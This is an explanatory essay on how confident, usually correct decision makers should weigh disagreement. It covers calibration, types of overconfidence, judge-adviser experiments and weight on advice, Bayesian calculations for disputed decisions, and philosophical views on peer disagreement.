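# Confident, often-correct decision makers: how they weigh disagreement, and what quick decisions cost

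## Track record, confidence and disagreement: the terms and the measures

Some people decide quickly, feel sure of their decisions and are usually right, so they have good reason to trust their own judgment. Psychologists who study judgment ask whether people trust themselves more than their results warrant, especially when someone competent disagrees.

Suppose a manager decides whether to launch each product proposed at her company, and the company eventually learns whether each decision was right, including the refusals, though real companies seldom do. A launch counts as a good decision if the product covers its costs within two years. Over the years, the manager has been right on 90% of her decisions, and a colleague who judges the same proposals has been right on 80%. One morning the manager wants to approve a product, and the colleague objects that it will lose money. She hears him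 out, replies that she is certain, and approves it that afternoon.

A manager who is right nine times out of ten hears a colleague's objection, keeps her own answer and decides that afternoon. She is the better judge of the two, so keeping her answer may well be correct, but she could still be too sure of it and have given the objection too little weight. Deciding quickly saves the company time, but it could lead to a failed product, and the colleague could conclude that objecting is pointless and stop doing it. It is also hard for the manager to know how sure to be, because most of her decisions seem to confirm that she was right to feel certain.

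A *disputed decision* is one on which at least one competent colleague disagreed before anyone knew the outcome. *Decisiveness* means settling on a choice quickly and stating it without hedging, whether or not the choice is right. *Deferral* means that members of a group go along with a person's view without contributing their own evidence or judgment. The manager was decisive about a disputed decision, and her colleague did not defer to her, though he might next time.

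### Being right and knowing how sure to be

A person's *track record* is the share of their past judgments that turned out right or, for estimates of a quantity such as next year's sales, their average past error. *Confidence* is how likely the person thinks a given judgment is to be right, stated as a probability where possible. The manager's track record is 90%, but when she calls herself certain, her confidence is at or near 100%.

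*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and results. If a person is well calibrated, about 80% of the judgments they hold with 80% confidence prove right, and the same match holds at 60% or 95%. Calibration is different from accuracy. If the colleague gives every judgment an 80% chance and about 80% of them prove right, he is well calibrated. The manager is right more often than he is, but she is badly calibrated because she is always certain and sometimes wrong.

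Researchers can measure miscalibration by subtracting a person's accuracy from their average confidence. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, a study in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, then stated the probability that their answer was within ten degrees of the true direction. By this measure, a manager who is 98% confident on average and right 90% of the time is overconfident by eight percentage points.

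A manager who is right 90% of the time and says "90%" about every decision is perfectly calibrated, but she has no idea which of her decisions are doubtful. If she instead holds 80 of every 100 decisions at 95% and the other 20 at 70%, and 76 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 prove right, her track record is still 90% and she is still well calibrated, but she also knows where her mistakes are likely to be. Zonca and colleagues call this ability *metacognitive sensitivity* and compute it as the correlation, across judgments, between a person's confidence and whether the answer was right. It matters in a dispute because she starts from a much weaker position when someone objects to a decision she holds at 70% than to one she holds at 95%.

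### Three kinds of overconfidence

*Overconfidence* is confidence above what results warrant. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, searched the psychological literature and found that researchers had been using the word for three different errors:

- Overestimation is an error about one's own performance. A student believes he answered five of ten quiz questions correctly when he got three.
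- Overplacement is an error about rank. A student guesses that she had the best score in the class when half the class did better.
- Overprecision is an error about how exact one's knowledge is. People who give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile usually make it too narrow, and on questions like this the true answer falls inside the range less than half the time.

About 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy counted dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and only 5% with overplacement. Yet overplacement alone can lead someone to mishandle a disagreement. If the manager knows that she is right 90% of the time but underestimates her colleague, believing he is right only 60% of the time, she will dismiss his objection too easily, and studying her own record won't correct that.

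A person can also overestimate their own performance while underplacing themselves relative to others, or the reverse. Moore and Healy explain that after a test, people have an imperfect sense of how they did and an even poorer sense of how others did. So they guess their own score partly from what they expected beforehand, and rely on that expectation even more when guessing others' scores. Suppose a student expects to get five out of ten, but the quiz is easy and the whole class scores nine. She feels that it went well but allows that luck may explain some of that feeling, so she guesses eight for herself. She knows less about the others and guesses seven for them. She has underestimated her own score and still wrongly placed herself above the class. On a hard quiz the pattern reverses, and people overestimate their scores while believing that they did worse than others.

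Moore and Healy developed this result about averages for quizzes. Applied to office work, it suggests that a person who does well at tasks most people find easy may be modest about her own success rate and still underestimate her colleagues'.

Overestimation and overprecision cannot be told apart in single yes-or-no judgments. In a classic study that Moore and Healy discuss, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how likely they were, from 50% to 100%, to have answered correctly. Someone who says 95% but is right only 80% of the time on such questions overrates their performance and is also too certain of what they know. Moore and Healy avoided this problem by asking people to estimate their score on a whole set of questions. The manager could likewise be asked how many of her last twenty decisions she thinks were right, and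 how far off that number could be.

Researchers disagree about whether a person who shows one of these errors is likely to show the others. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, found that the three kinds share a common core that stays stable over short and long periods. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, tested the same people on tasks as different as predicting baseball results and guessing strangers' weights from photographs, and found mixed evidence for a stable trait. Until this is settled, it is safer to check a person on the kind of judgment at stake than to label them "overconfident" because of how they behave elsewhere.

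### Measuring how far a disagreement moves someone

Psychologists measure how much other people's opinions influence a decision with the *judge-adviser experiment*, in which a person, called the judge, answers a question, sees someone else's answer, and may then revise. The questions usually ask for a number, such as the calories in a food, the date of an event or the distance between two cities. According to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, researchers like such questions because the answer can shift by any amount, so they can measure advice-taking on a continuous scale.

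Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gives an example of the procedure. Thirty students answered 15 questions about the dates of historical events from the last 300 years. For each one they typed their best estimate and a range that they were 95% sure contained the true date. They then answered the same questions again, but this time the computer showed them their first estimate next to that of an adviser, identified only by a letter. The computer had picked the adviser's estimate at random from 50 answers that other students had given in an earlier study. The students did not learn the correct dates during the experiment, and each final answer with a better than average accuracy score earned a small bonus.

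The first answer is recorded before the advice appears, so the researcher can see exactly how much the person changed it. The random draw makes the adviser a typical peer, and the bonus gives people a reason to use the advice as well as they can.

The measure is the *weight on advice*, the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the adviser's that one moves:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

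One of Yaniv's questions was when the Suez Canal first opened. In his sample item, the first estimate is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. If the student then settles on 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the adviser's estimate, so her weight on advice is 20/75, or 0.27. It would be 0 if she stayed at 1905, 0.5 if she split the difference and 1 if she switched to 1830. The formula can't be used when the two estimates are identical, because there is no distance to move. It also assumes that the final answer lies between the two estimates, as it did in over 95% of Yaniv's cases.

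The manager's decision is a yes or a no, so it can't move partway toward her colleague's view either. For decisions like this, researchers measure the change in confidence instead of the weight given to advice. According to *Advice-taking in the Dates task*, an appendix to a thesis on advice, Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) briefly showed people two boxes of dots and asked which held more. The participants rated their confidence, received advice, and then answered and rated their confidence again. If the manager was 95% sure before her colleague spoke and 85% sure afterwards, his objection lowered her confidence by ten points, even though she still approved the product. Someone who looked only at the approval would conclude that she had ignored him.

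A person's average weight does not show whether they move a little toward the advice every time or ignore it most of the time. A group average of 0.27 could come from people who all move about a quarter of the way, or from people who ignore the advice on 73 questions out of 100 and adopt it completely on the other 27. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues pooled more than 100,000 judgments from 49 judge-adviser studies and sorted them into declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised, and outright adoption was fairly rare.

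The laboratory also differs from the manager's office in ways that probably have opposite effects on how much weight people give advice. Yaniv's students answered in private and did not have to justify their answers, so they had no face to save, unlike a manager who changes her mind in front of her team. But the students saw only a number, whereas the manager heard her colleague's reasons. According to *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews these experiments, people give an adviser's opinion more weight when they can discuss the question with the adviser.

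### When a low weight is a mistake

The best weight to give advice depends on the true answer, so 0.27 alone does not show that the student was stubborn. The canal opened in 1869. Her first estimate was 36 years too late and the adviser's was 39 years too early, so a weight of 0.48 would have given her the right year. By moving to 1885, she cut her error from 36 years to 16. But if the canal had opened in 1910, the same advice would have led her away from the truth, and a weight of 0 would have been best.

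People must decide how much weight to give advice before they know the answer, so hindsight about one question is a poor guide. A more useful standard is the *optimal weight*, the weight on advice that would make the final judgment most accurate, given how accurate the judge and adviser each are. It is about one half when they are equally accurate. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) shows that the optimal weight falls as the judge gets better relative to the adviser, but never reaches zero as long as the adviser's estimates carry some information. *Under-weighting*, which psychologists call egocentric discounting, means giving another person's view less than its optimal weight.

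A claim that judges under-weight advice therefore depends on a comparison with the weight the advice deserved, and *Context of advice* points out that many experiments do not give enough detail to make one. In one experiment the chapter describes, the "advice" came from a random number generator, so any weight above zero was too much. The chapter also notes that when the adviser is a real expert and the judge is a novice, even a weight of 0.5 can be too little. A weight of 0.27 would be far too high in the first case and much too low in the second.

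The manager is therefore entitled to give her colleague's opinion less weight than he gives hers. How much less depends on both their records, so she cannot defend her certainty by citing only her own 90%.

### Disagreements that nobody can score

These measures assume that there is a right answer. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, separate questions with one correct answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, from subjective or uncertain ones, such as the rating of a service provider. They put stock forecasts in the second group. For judging a decision maker, it makes more sense to put forecasts in the first group, because they can be scored once events supply the answer. Nobody can score a disagreement about values or aims.

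*Context of advice* gives the example of Sally, who asks her co-worker Hanan where to go on holiday. Hanan means well but does not fully know what Sally likes, and recommends a place that does not suit her. Sally would be right to discount the recommendation, but this is no reason to doubt Hanan's judgment. If Hanan had warned her that it rains there all through August, that would be a factual claim, and Sally should weigh it by how reliable Hanan is about such things.

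Objections at work often contain both forecasts and value judgments. The manager's colleague might say that the product will lose money, that it will bring in complaints from parents, and that the company should not be selling it to teenagers. The first two are forecasts, which the manager can write down with a probability and a date. Her 90% record on launches gives her view some weight, at least on whether the product will lose money. It gives her no advantage on whether the company should sell to teenagers, because sales figures can't settle that question. If her view prevails there, it is because she has the better argument or because she is in charge.

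Even the 90% depends on what counts as success, which here means that the product covers its costs within two years. A colleague who cared more about complaints would score the same decisions differently, and the decision maker's record could be better or much worse by that measure. Neither of them will know which until someone counts the complaints.

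## How far a disagreement should move someone who is usually right

The manager's 90% accuracy rate covers all her decisions, including the many that nobody disputed. When a competent colleague objects, she is usually less than 90% likely to be right, and her track record and the colleague's are enough to estimate how much less.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the manager's mistakes and her colleague's are independent, so he is right 80% of the time whether or not she is. Out of 100 decisions, she gets 90 right. He agrees with her on 72 of those and wrongly disputes the other 18. Of her 10 mistakes, he catches 8 and misses 2. They therefore disagree on 26 decisions, and she is right on 18 of them, or 69%. They agree on the other 74, and she is right on 72 of them, or 97%.

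If p is her track record and q is his, then:

chance that she is right when they disagree = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

The numerator is the chance that she is right and he is wrong. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that he is right and she is wrong, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right.

So the manager should keep her answer when her colleague objects, but her confidence should drop to about 69%. Whether that is high enough to launch depends on how much a failed product would cost.

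If the two people have the same track record, the formula gives 50%, however good they both are. Two people who are each right 99% of the time disagree on only about 2 decisions in 100, but each is right on only half of those.

A second objection lowers the manager's chance of being right much further. Suppose another colleague, also right 80% of the time and independent of both, objects too. Both colleagues wrongly dispute 3.6 of her 90 good decisions and rightly dispute 6.4 of her 10 mistakes. Her chance of being right is now 3.6 out of 10, or 36%, so she should change her mind. Using odds is a quicker way to get the same answer. She starts at 9 to 1, and each objection from someone who is right 80% of the time divides the odds by 4. Agreement from a colleague with that record multiplies them by 4, so one supporter and one objector leave her odds at 9 to 1.

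If she is well calibrated, she can start from her confidence in the particular decision instead of her overall accuracy of 90%. An objection from a colleague who is right 80% of the time then lowers her confidence from 95% to 83%, or from 70% to 37%. But he probably finds the doubtful cases harder too. If he is right on 85% of the decisions she is 95% sure of and on 60% of those she is 70% sure of, his objection lowers her confidence to 77% and 61% respectively.

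It also matters whether she wants to approve or refuse. Suppose only 300 of every 1,000 proposed products would succeed, and each person is as accurate on good proposals as on bad ones. The manager approves 270 of the good ones and 70 of the bad ones. Her colleague objects to 54 of those 270 and 56 of those 70. When she wants to approve and he objects, she is right 54 times out of 110, or 49%, even though she is right on 90% of all her decisions. When she wants to refuse and he wants to launch, she is right 84% of the time. A manager in a business where most new products fail should check how often her approvals were right before she relies on her record to override an objection to a launch.

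### When both people make the same mistakes

Colleagues have often read the same market report or learned the business from the same boss, so they tend to be wrong about the same decisions. In the table, the track records stay at 90% and 80%, but shared mistakes rise from 2 in 100 to 6 in 100.

| Out of 100 decisions | Independent mistakes | More shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 72 | 76 |
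| Only the manager is right | 18 | 14 |
| Only the colleague is right | 8 | 4 |
| Both are wrong | 2 | 6 |
| Manager's chance of being right when they disagree | 69% | 78% |
| Manager's chance of being right when they agree | 97% | 93% |

The manager can reasonably give less weight to objections from someone who makes the same mistakes she does, but she should also be less reassured when he agrees with her. If he missed all ten of her mistakes, every objection he made would be wrong, and she would learn almost nothing from his agreement.

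The people who object may also share the same mistakes. If two colleagues always reach the same view, the second objection adds nothing, and the manager should stay at 69% instead of falling to 36%. The philosopher Kelly writes in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence." He cites G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford almost all accepted a certain distinction about truth, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen doubted that this was an accident, and Kelly concludes that Cohen should sharply discount the number of people on each side. People can also make the opposite mistake. In experiments reviewed in *Context of advice*, they tended to treat several advisers as one.

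### Estimates of a number

When the dispute is about a number, the manager can move part of the way. Suppose that she and her colleague each forecast a product's sales, that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. Call her typical error a and his b, where a typical error is the square root of the average squared error. If she gives his forecast a weight of w, the average squared error of her final forecast is:

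(1 − w)²a² + w²b²

As w rises, the first term shrinks, because she relies less on her own errors, and the second grows, because she takes on more of his. The total is smallest when (1 − w)a² = wb², which gives:

optimal weight on advice = a² / (a² + b²)

Bednarik and Schultze derive the same result for errors that follow a bell curve. If the manager's typical error is 1,000 units and her colleague's is 1,500, the optimal weight on his forecast is 1/(1 + 2.25), or 0.31. So if she forecasts 10,000 sales and he forecasts 8,000, she should settle on about 9,400. Over many forecasts, this would cut her typical error from 1,000 to about 830, even though he is the worse forecaster, because they often err in opposite directions and some of the error cancels out.

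In practice, she may not know how much better she is. She could average the two forecasts, which would leave her with a typical error of about 900, worse than with the optimal weight but better than if she ignored him. Averaging beats the better forecaster's own estimate as long as the other forecaster's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large.

According to Bednarik and Schultze, Soll and Larrick used a 2009 model to compare averaging two estimates with choosing the one that seems more accurate. They found that averaging usually does better, unless one person is much more accurate and it is easy to tell which one. Averaging has less of an advantage when the two people share a bias. In four experiments by Soll and Larrick, people who often averaged were mostly more accurate than people who often chose.

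Bednarik and Schultze also allow unequal weights, and they consider a judge who overrates her advantage threefold. With the manager's figures, this mistake would lead her to give her colleague's forecast a weight of 0.13 instead of 0.31. Her typical error would be about 890, still slightly better than averaging. But if the two were equally good, the same mistake would give her a typical error of 790, against 710 for a plain average. She should therefore use unequal weights when she has good evidence of a sizeable difference in accuracy, and average when the difference is small or hard to see.

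All these gains come from errors that cancel. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe an estimate as the truth plus random error plus a constant bias, and if everyone shares the same bias, averaging reduces only the random error. If both forecasts are 500 units too high because both people trusted the same optimistic report, any weighted average of them will also be 500 units too high. Random errors can be correlated too, and if the correlation between the manager's errors and her colleague's is 0.5, the optimal weight on his forecast falls from 0.31 to 0.14. It reaches zero at a correlation of about 0.67.

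### When two equally good judges disagree

These calculations use only the two people's past results, not the manager's sense that her reasoning is sound this time. Philosophers disagree about whether she may count that sense. Their debate is mostly about *epistemic peers*, people who have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly.

According to the *equal weight view*, people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) defends a position of this kind with the example of two friends who often split restaurant bills in their heads. They usually agree, and when they don't, each is right equally often. One evening, one gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. Neither is tired, drunk or more confident than usual. Christensen argues that the first friend should now consider the two answers about equally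 likely.

When two people disagree, their answers need not each be 50% likely to be right, because both could be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of two students who sometimes reach different answers to a maths problem. In 40% of those cases one student is right, in 40% the other is, and in 20% neither is.

Christensen thinks disagreement should make even someone who feels certain less confident. He imagines two people who can simply "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime. Both are extremely accurate, but each is very occasionally wrong. If they disagree about a number, each should become less sure, even though the answer still looks obvious to them. A person who decides quickly by intuition and is usually right is in a similar position. Her rare mistakes also feel obviously correct, so she can't use that feeling to work out whether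 she or the other person is wrong.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, supports the equal weight view with a *bootstrapping* argument. Two friends judge which horse won in a long series of races, without learning the results. At first they think they are equally good at this. Suppose the first friend is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70 and would conclude that she is the better judge. But she has learned only that they disagreed, which can't show who made the mistakes. Elga concludes that she was never entitled to the 70% confidence.

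This argument doesn't undermine the manager's 69%, because her 90% and her colleague's 80% are based on whether products succeeded or failed. But she would be bootstrapping if she counted herself right in every dispute without waiting for the sales figures. They agree on 74 decisions out of 100, so she would record him as right 74% of the time and herself as right every time.

### Whether the person who reasoned correctly may stand firm

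Kelly rejects the equal weight view. He imagines two people who study the same evidence about a claim, which supports 20% confidence. One arrives at 20% and the other at 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly objects that the evidence then no longer matters, because the two opinions alone determine the answer. He also imagines two people who misread evidence that supports only 30% confidence, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. If they split the difference, both end up at 80%, and he finds it hard to believe that this is reasonable just because two mistaken people compared notes.

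Kelly proposes the *total evidence view*, on which the original evidence and the opinions both count. The person who correctly arrived at 20% should move towards 50%, but not all the way. To explain why she should move at all, he gives the example of a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues. One after another, they examine it independently and tell her that it is flawed. The proof is sound, but it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain, because she knows that she can make mistakes and that her colleagues are good at finding them. As more people judge the question independently, their opinions count for more relative to the original evidence.

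Kelly replies that the bootstrapping argument works only against people who favour themselves in every dispute. He thinks someone's confidence that she is right should depend on the evidence in each case rather than stay fixed at 70%, and that sometimes she should conclude that the mistake is probably her own. He also thinks disagreements can sometimes justify a lower opinion of the other person. If someone seems sensible at the first meeting of a seminar and then defends one claim after another with flimsy arguments, the other members may reasonably stop regarding him as a peer.

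Elga anticipates part of this reply, arguing that even if one friend really has judged the races better, comparing verdicts gives her no evidence that she has. His case differs in part from Kelly's, since Elga's friends compare only their answers, while the members of Kelly's seminar hear each other's reasons. But hearing the reasons does not fully solve the problem because, as Kelly admits, someone too dogmatic to see the merits of an argument may feel exactly like someone who has found a real flaw in it. A person with a long record of being right still faces this danger, since she will often have been correct when an objection seemed weak to her.

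Kelly had earlier defended a bolder position, the *right reasons view*. On this view, whoever assessed the evidence correctly may keep their original confidence, because the two opposing opinions cancel out and leave the evidence as it was. He gave it up after concluding that the cancelled opinions still push a person towards doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Titelbaum later defended the view by arguing that a false belief about what is rational is itself a failure of rationality, so other people's mistaken opinions cannot make a correct response to the evidence irrational. The main objection is that most people think a diner who worked out the bill correctly should still become less sure when an equally reliable friend gets a different answer.

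Other philosophers argue that people may favour their own view because they cannot avoid trusting their own faculties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a novice could use the same argument to dismiss an expert. Others hold that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable conclusion, so neither person needs to move. Christensen responds with the example of two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis. One gives a 65% chance to a theory that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other gives it 35%. Christensen thinks the first doctor would be wrong to prescribe the treatment while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's figure just as well as her own.

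A person may sometimes dismiss a peer's answer almost entirely. In another version of the restaurant example, the friend announces that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Kelly argues that the evidence against $450 is so strong that it outweighs the friend's opinion. Christensen argues that checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that the friend has probably not done it. On his account, the person's confidence matters only as a sign of how reliable the method is.

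Philosophers have not settled how far disagreement should move someone. According to *More hope for conciliationism* (2025), the family of views that includes Elga's and Christensen's has received mostly criticism since they proposed it. In *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, Weatherson (2013) objects that anyone who follows the equal weight view must become less confident in it, because not everyone believes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a similar worry applies to the total evidence view, since it also requires people to adjust their beliefs when their peers disagree.

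### When the two are not equals

Elga's full version of the equal weight view also covers people who are not equally reliable. On this view, when a disagreement arises, a person's confidence that she is right should equal the probability she would have given to being right in such a disagreement, setting aside her reasoning about the disputed question. For the manager, who knows both track records and assumes independent mistakes, that probability is 69%. The name "equal weight" is therefore slightly misleading, because the view gives more weight to the better judge.

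The figure may also reflect the circumstances of the dispute, such as how tired each person is or how absurd the other's answer seems. If the manager finds her colleague's objection ridiculous, and such objections have nearly always proved wrong, she may stay well above 69%. But if she has had to concede about half of those disputes, her feeling that he is being ridiculous is no evidence that she is right. She can find out which is the case only from how past disputes ended, because her overall 90% doesn't show it.

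On the total evidence view, both the track records and the evidence in the particular case count. If the sales data really support the manager, she may remain more than 69% confident. If they support her colleague, she should be less confident than that and perhaps change her mind, despite having the better record. On the right reasons view, the records make no difference to the person who has read the evidence correctly. This gives the manager little practical help, since she and her colleague each believe they have read it correctly.

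These views differ less in practice when the two people can check the disputed step. If the colleague says that the forecast counts some customers twice, the manager can open the spreadsheet, and what she finds should matter more than either person's track record. If he says only that customers will tire of the product within a year, there may be nothing to check before the launch. She then has little to go on besides their track records and her feeling that he is wrong, a feeling she also had when she made some of her past mistakes.

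## Checking for under-weighting: what experiments show about confident and accurate people

Judge-adviser experiments measure how accurate people are and how far they move towards advice, so researchers can check whether people give advice the weight it deserves. Most people give it too little weight, including those who know more than average. This usually makes them slightly less accurate, but the loss is larger when the adviser is more accurate than they are.

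### How much weight people give advice

In a meta-analysis of 129 datasets from judge-adviser experiments, with 17,296 participants, the average weight on advice was 0.39. Participants gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers whom the researchers presented as high in quality, 0.37 to those described neutrally and 0.32 to those presented as low in quality. Studies that found low weights seem to have been published less often, so the true average may be below 0.39. The participants' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

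It is hard to tell whether these weights were too low without knowing how accurate the advisers were. An adviser whose typical error is half the judge's should get a weight of 0.8, and one whose typical error is twice the judge's should get 0.2. People gave better advisers more weight, but only within a narrow range, so if the advisers differed that much, people gave too little weight to the good ones and too much to the poor ones.

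An average weight also mixes cases in which people declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Helmer and colleagues (2026) treat the choice among these three responses as a separate first step, after which only people who compromise decide how far to move. They found large differences between studies and between people.

The distinction matters because the same average weight can make a forecast better or worse. When the manager moved 31% of the way towards her colleague's sales forecast every time, her typical error fell from 1,000 units to about 830. If she instead adopted his forecast on a random 31% of occasions and ignored it on the rest, her typical error would rise to about 1,180. Unless she can tell which of his forecasts to adopt, she would do better to ignore them all.

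### Better-informed people discount more

In Yaniv's first study, thirty students estimated the dates of historical events and gave advice an average weight of 0.27. Yaniv split them into a better-informed and a less-informed half by the accuracy of their first answers. The better-informed half gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the less-informed half gave it 0.33.

Confident, accurate participants were right to rely less on advice, but they discounted it too much. The optimal-weight formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much weight they should have given it.

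| | Better-informed half | Less-informed half |
|---|---|---|
| Average error before advice | 46.3 years | 66.0 years |
| Advisers' average error | 49.6 years | 49.6 years |
| Rough optimal weight on advice | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Weight they gave | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Average error after advice | 38.9 years | 50.7 years |

Both halves gave the advice about 0.3 less weight than they should have. The better-informed half's weight of 0.20 would suit advisers whose errors were twice as large as the students' own, but the advisers' errors were only 7% larger. The less-informed half should have relied mainly on the advisers, who were more accurate, but still relied mainly on themselves.

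The calculation assumes that the students' errors were independent of the advisers', that neither group tended to guess too early or too late, and that average errors can stand in for the typical errors in the formula. The result does not depend heavily on independence. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the optimal weights would be about 0.43 and 0.77, and both halves would still have given advice much too little weight. Yaniv sorted the students into halves using the same answers that their error figures come from. Some people in the better half had probably just guessed well that day, so that half perhaps should have given advice slightly more weight than 0.47.

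Yaniv made his own estimate by using the true dates to calculate the best weight for each question. These weights averaged 0.44, which puts the students' overall shortfall at 0.17. His figure is lower partly because it counts every question equally, while the formula gives more influence to questions with large errors.

The shortfall had little effect on the students' accuracy. If they had each given the advice 0.17 more weight on every question, their final errors would have been only 3% to 6% smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Small departures from the optimal weight do little harm. If the manager gave her colleague's forecasts a weight of 0.20, her typical error would be about 850, compared with 830 at the optimal 0.31 and 1,000 if she ignored him, so she would still get most of the benefit of his advice.

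This applies to estimates she can adjust. On a yes-or-no decision, if an objection should lower her confidence from 90% to 69% but she lowers it only to 85%, she may go ahead with a launch she would have stopped at 69%.

### Advice that is far from one's own view

In a second study, Yaniv found that usually accurate people took the least notice of advice that was far from their own estimates. The 48 students each answered 24 questions about dates, and for each question a computer chose advice from a pool of 120 earlier answers. The advice was near the student's estimate, at a middling distance or far away, with average gaps of about 24, 50 and 94 years.

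| Weight on advice | Near | Middling | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-informed half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less-informed half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The better-informed students cut their average error by 6%, from 35.4 to 33.2 years, and the less-informed by 27%, from 63.5 to 46.7 years. Yaniv suggests that when an adviser's answer is very different from their own, people whose first guesses are usually close to the truth assume the adviser is wrong, while people who know less suspect that they are wrong themselves.

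The better-informed students' assumption is reasonable up to a point. Suppose the manager forecasts 10,000 sales and her colleague forecasts 4,000. On the formula's assumptions, she should expect her own error to account for 31% of the gap, however large the gap is. She should expect to be about 600 too high if the gap is 2,000 units and about 1,850 too high if it is 6,000, as it is here, so a larger gap calls for a larger correction. She has reason to give his forecast less weight only if his forecasts are occasionally far off, because a huge gap is then a sign that this is one of those forecasts. But if she makes rare, large mistakes of her own, a huge gap is also how she would find out about them.

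In a third study, Yaniv created the advice by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years, so that half of it pointed towards the true date and half pointed away. The better-informed half of participants gave far advice a weight of 0.27 when it pointed towards the truth and 0.18 when it pointed away. They could partly tell good advice from bad, which Yaniv attributes to what they could recall in its support. In this study the less-informed participants also gave far advice less weight than near advice, so people who know more are not the only ones who do this.

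Yaniv compared only three distances. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments that covered the whole range. They found that people also gave low weight to very near advice, mostly because they saw no need to change an answer that was already so close. As the gap grew, people moved further towards the advice, but by a smaller share of the gap. Yaniv's figures fit this pattern. Multiplying average weights by average gaps suggests that his better-informed students moved about 8 years towards near advice and 16 years towards far advice.

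Schultze and colleagues also found that advice close to people's own estimates made them more confident in their final answers, even when they kept their original estimates. Someone who looked only at the weight they gave the advice would conclude that they had ignored it. As with any agreement, the gain in confidence is justified only if the person and the adviser did not rely on the same source.

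### Advisers with known track records

Yaniv's students knew nothing about their advisers, but participants in the experiments by Zonca and colleagues could learn exactly how good each adviser was. The 89 participants judged the direction of each cloud of moving dots and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction. The researchers paid them for accurate first and final answers.

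Each participant worked with seven advisers, for 54 rounds with each. The researchers built the advisers from the participant's own results. One adviser matched the participant in every respect. Each of the other six differed in one way, by being more or less accurate, more or less confident, or better or worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, if a participant was right half the time, the more accurate adviser was right 70% of the time and the less accurate one 30%.

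The researchers also built a statistical model that calculated the best possible final answer in each round. It used only what the participant could know then: both answers, both confidence ratings and the results of earlier rounds. This let them measure how much accuracy people lost by weighting advice badly, not only whether advice helped.

In the first experiment, with 46 people, advice raised average accuracy from 42% to 51%. Participants gave the seven advisers' advice an average weight of 0.36, but the weight should have been about 0.5 because the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. In the second experiment, 43 people were shown their own and the adviser's accuracy, average confidence and ability to tell right answers from wrong ones before each set of rounds. They gave advice an average weight of 0.35, and the added information did not bring them significantly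 closer to the best weights overall.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy participants lost compared with the model.

| Adviser, compared with the participant | Learning from results only | Also told both records |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 12 | 10 |
| Better at telling right answers from wrong | 8 | 6 |
| The same in every respect | 4 | 4 |
| Less confident | 4 | no significant loss |
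| More confident | no significant loss | no significant loss |
| Worse at telling right answers from wrong | no significant loss | no significant loss |
| Less accurate | no significant loss | no significant loss |

People missed out on the most accuracy when they had the best advisers. In the first experiment, participants with the more accurate adviser improved by 16 points but still finished 6 points below the adviser's accuracy. They would have done better by copying every one of the adviser's answers, and better still by combining those answers well with their own.

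The row for the less accurate adviser is closest to the manager's situation with her colleague. People got roughly the benefit this adviser's advice could offer, which was small, so they lost almost nothing. A person who is much better than her adviser may therefore lose little by under-weighting his advice. She loses most when she under-weights someone better than she is, and an adviser with a worse overall record can still be better on a particular kind of question.

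At the end of each set of rounds in the first experiment, participants estimated their own accuracy and the adviser's. They put themselves at 55% and the advisers at 56%, when the true figures were 46% and 45%. They overestimated both but did not rate themselves above the advisers. They also noticed which adviser was more accurate than they were, but did not act on it enough. The researchers conclude that people trust themselves more by default and then adjust too little for what they know about the adviser.

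Participants also used the adviser's confidence much less than their own. When an adviser was unusually sure of an answer and the participants were not, they should have moved much further toward the adviser's answer than they did. But they gave too much weight to advisers who were confident on average, whether or not those advisers were more accurate.

### Are the overconfident also the accurate?

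Zonca and colleagues found that the more overconfident people were, the less weight they gave advice and the further their weights were from the best ones. In the first experiment, participants' average confidence was 69% and their accuracy was 46%, a gap of 23 points. Telling participants their own confidence and accuracy figures in the second experiment reduced the gap to 16 points.

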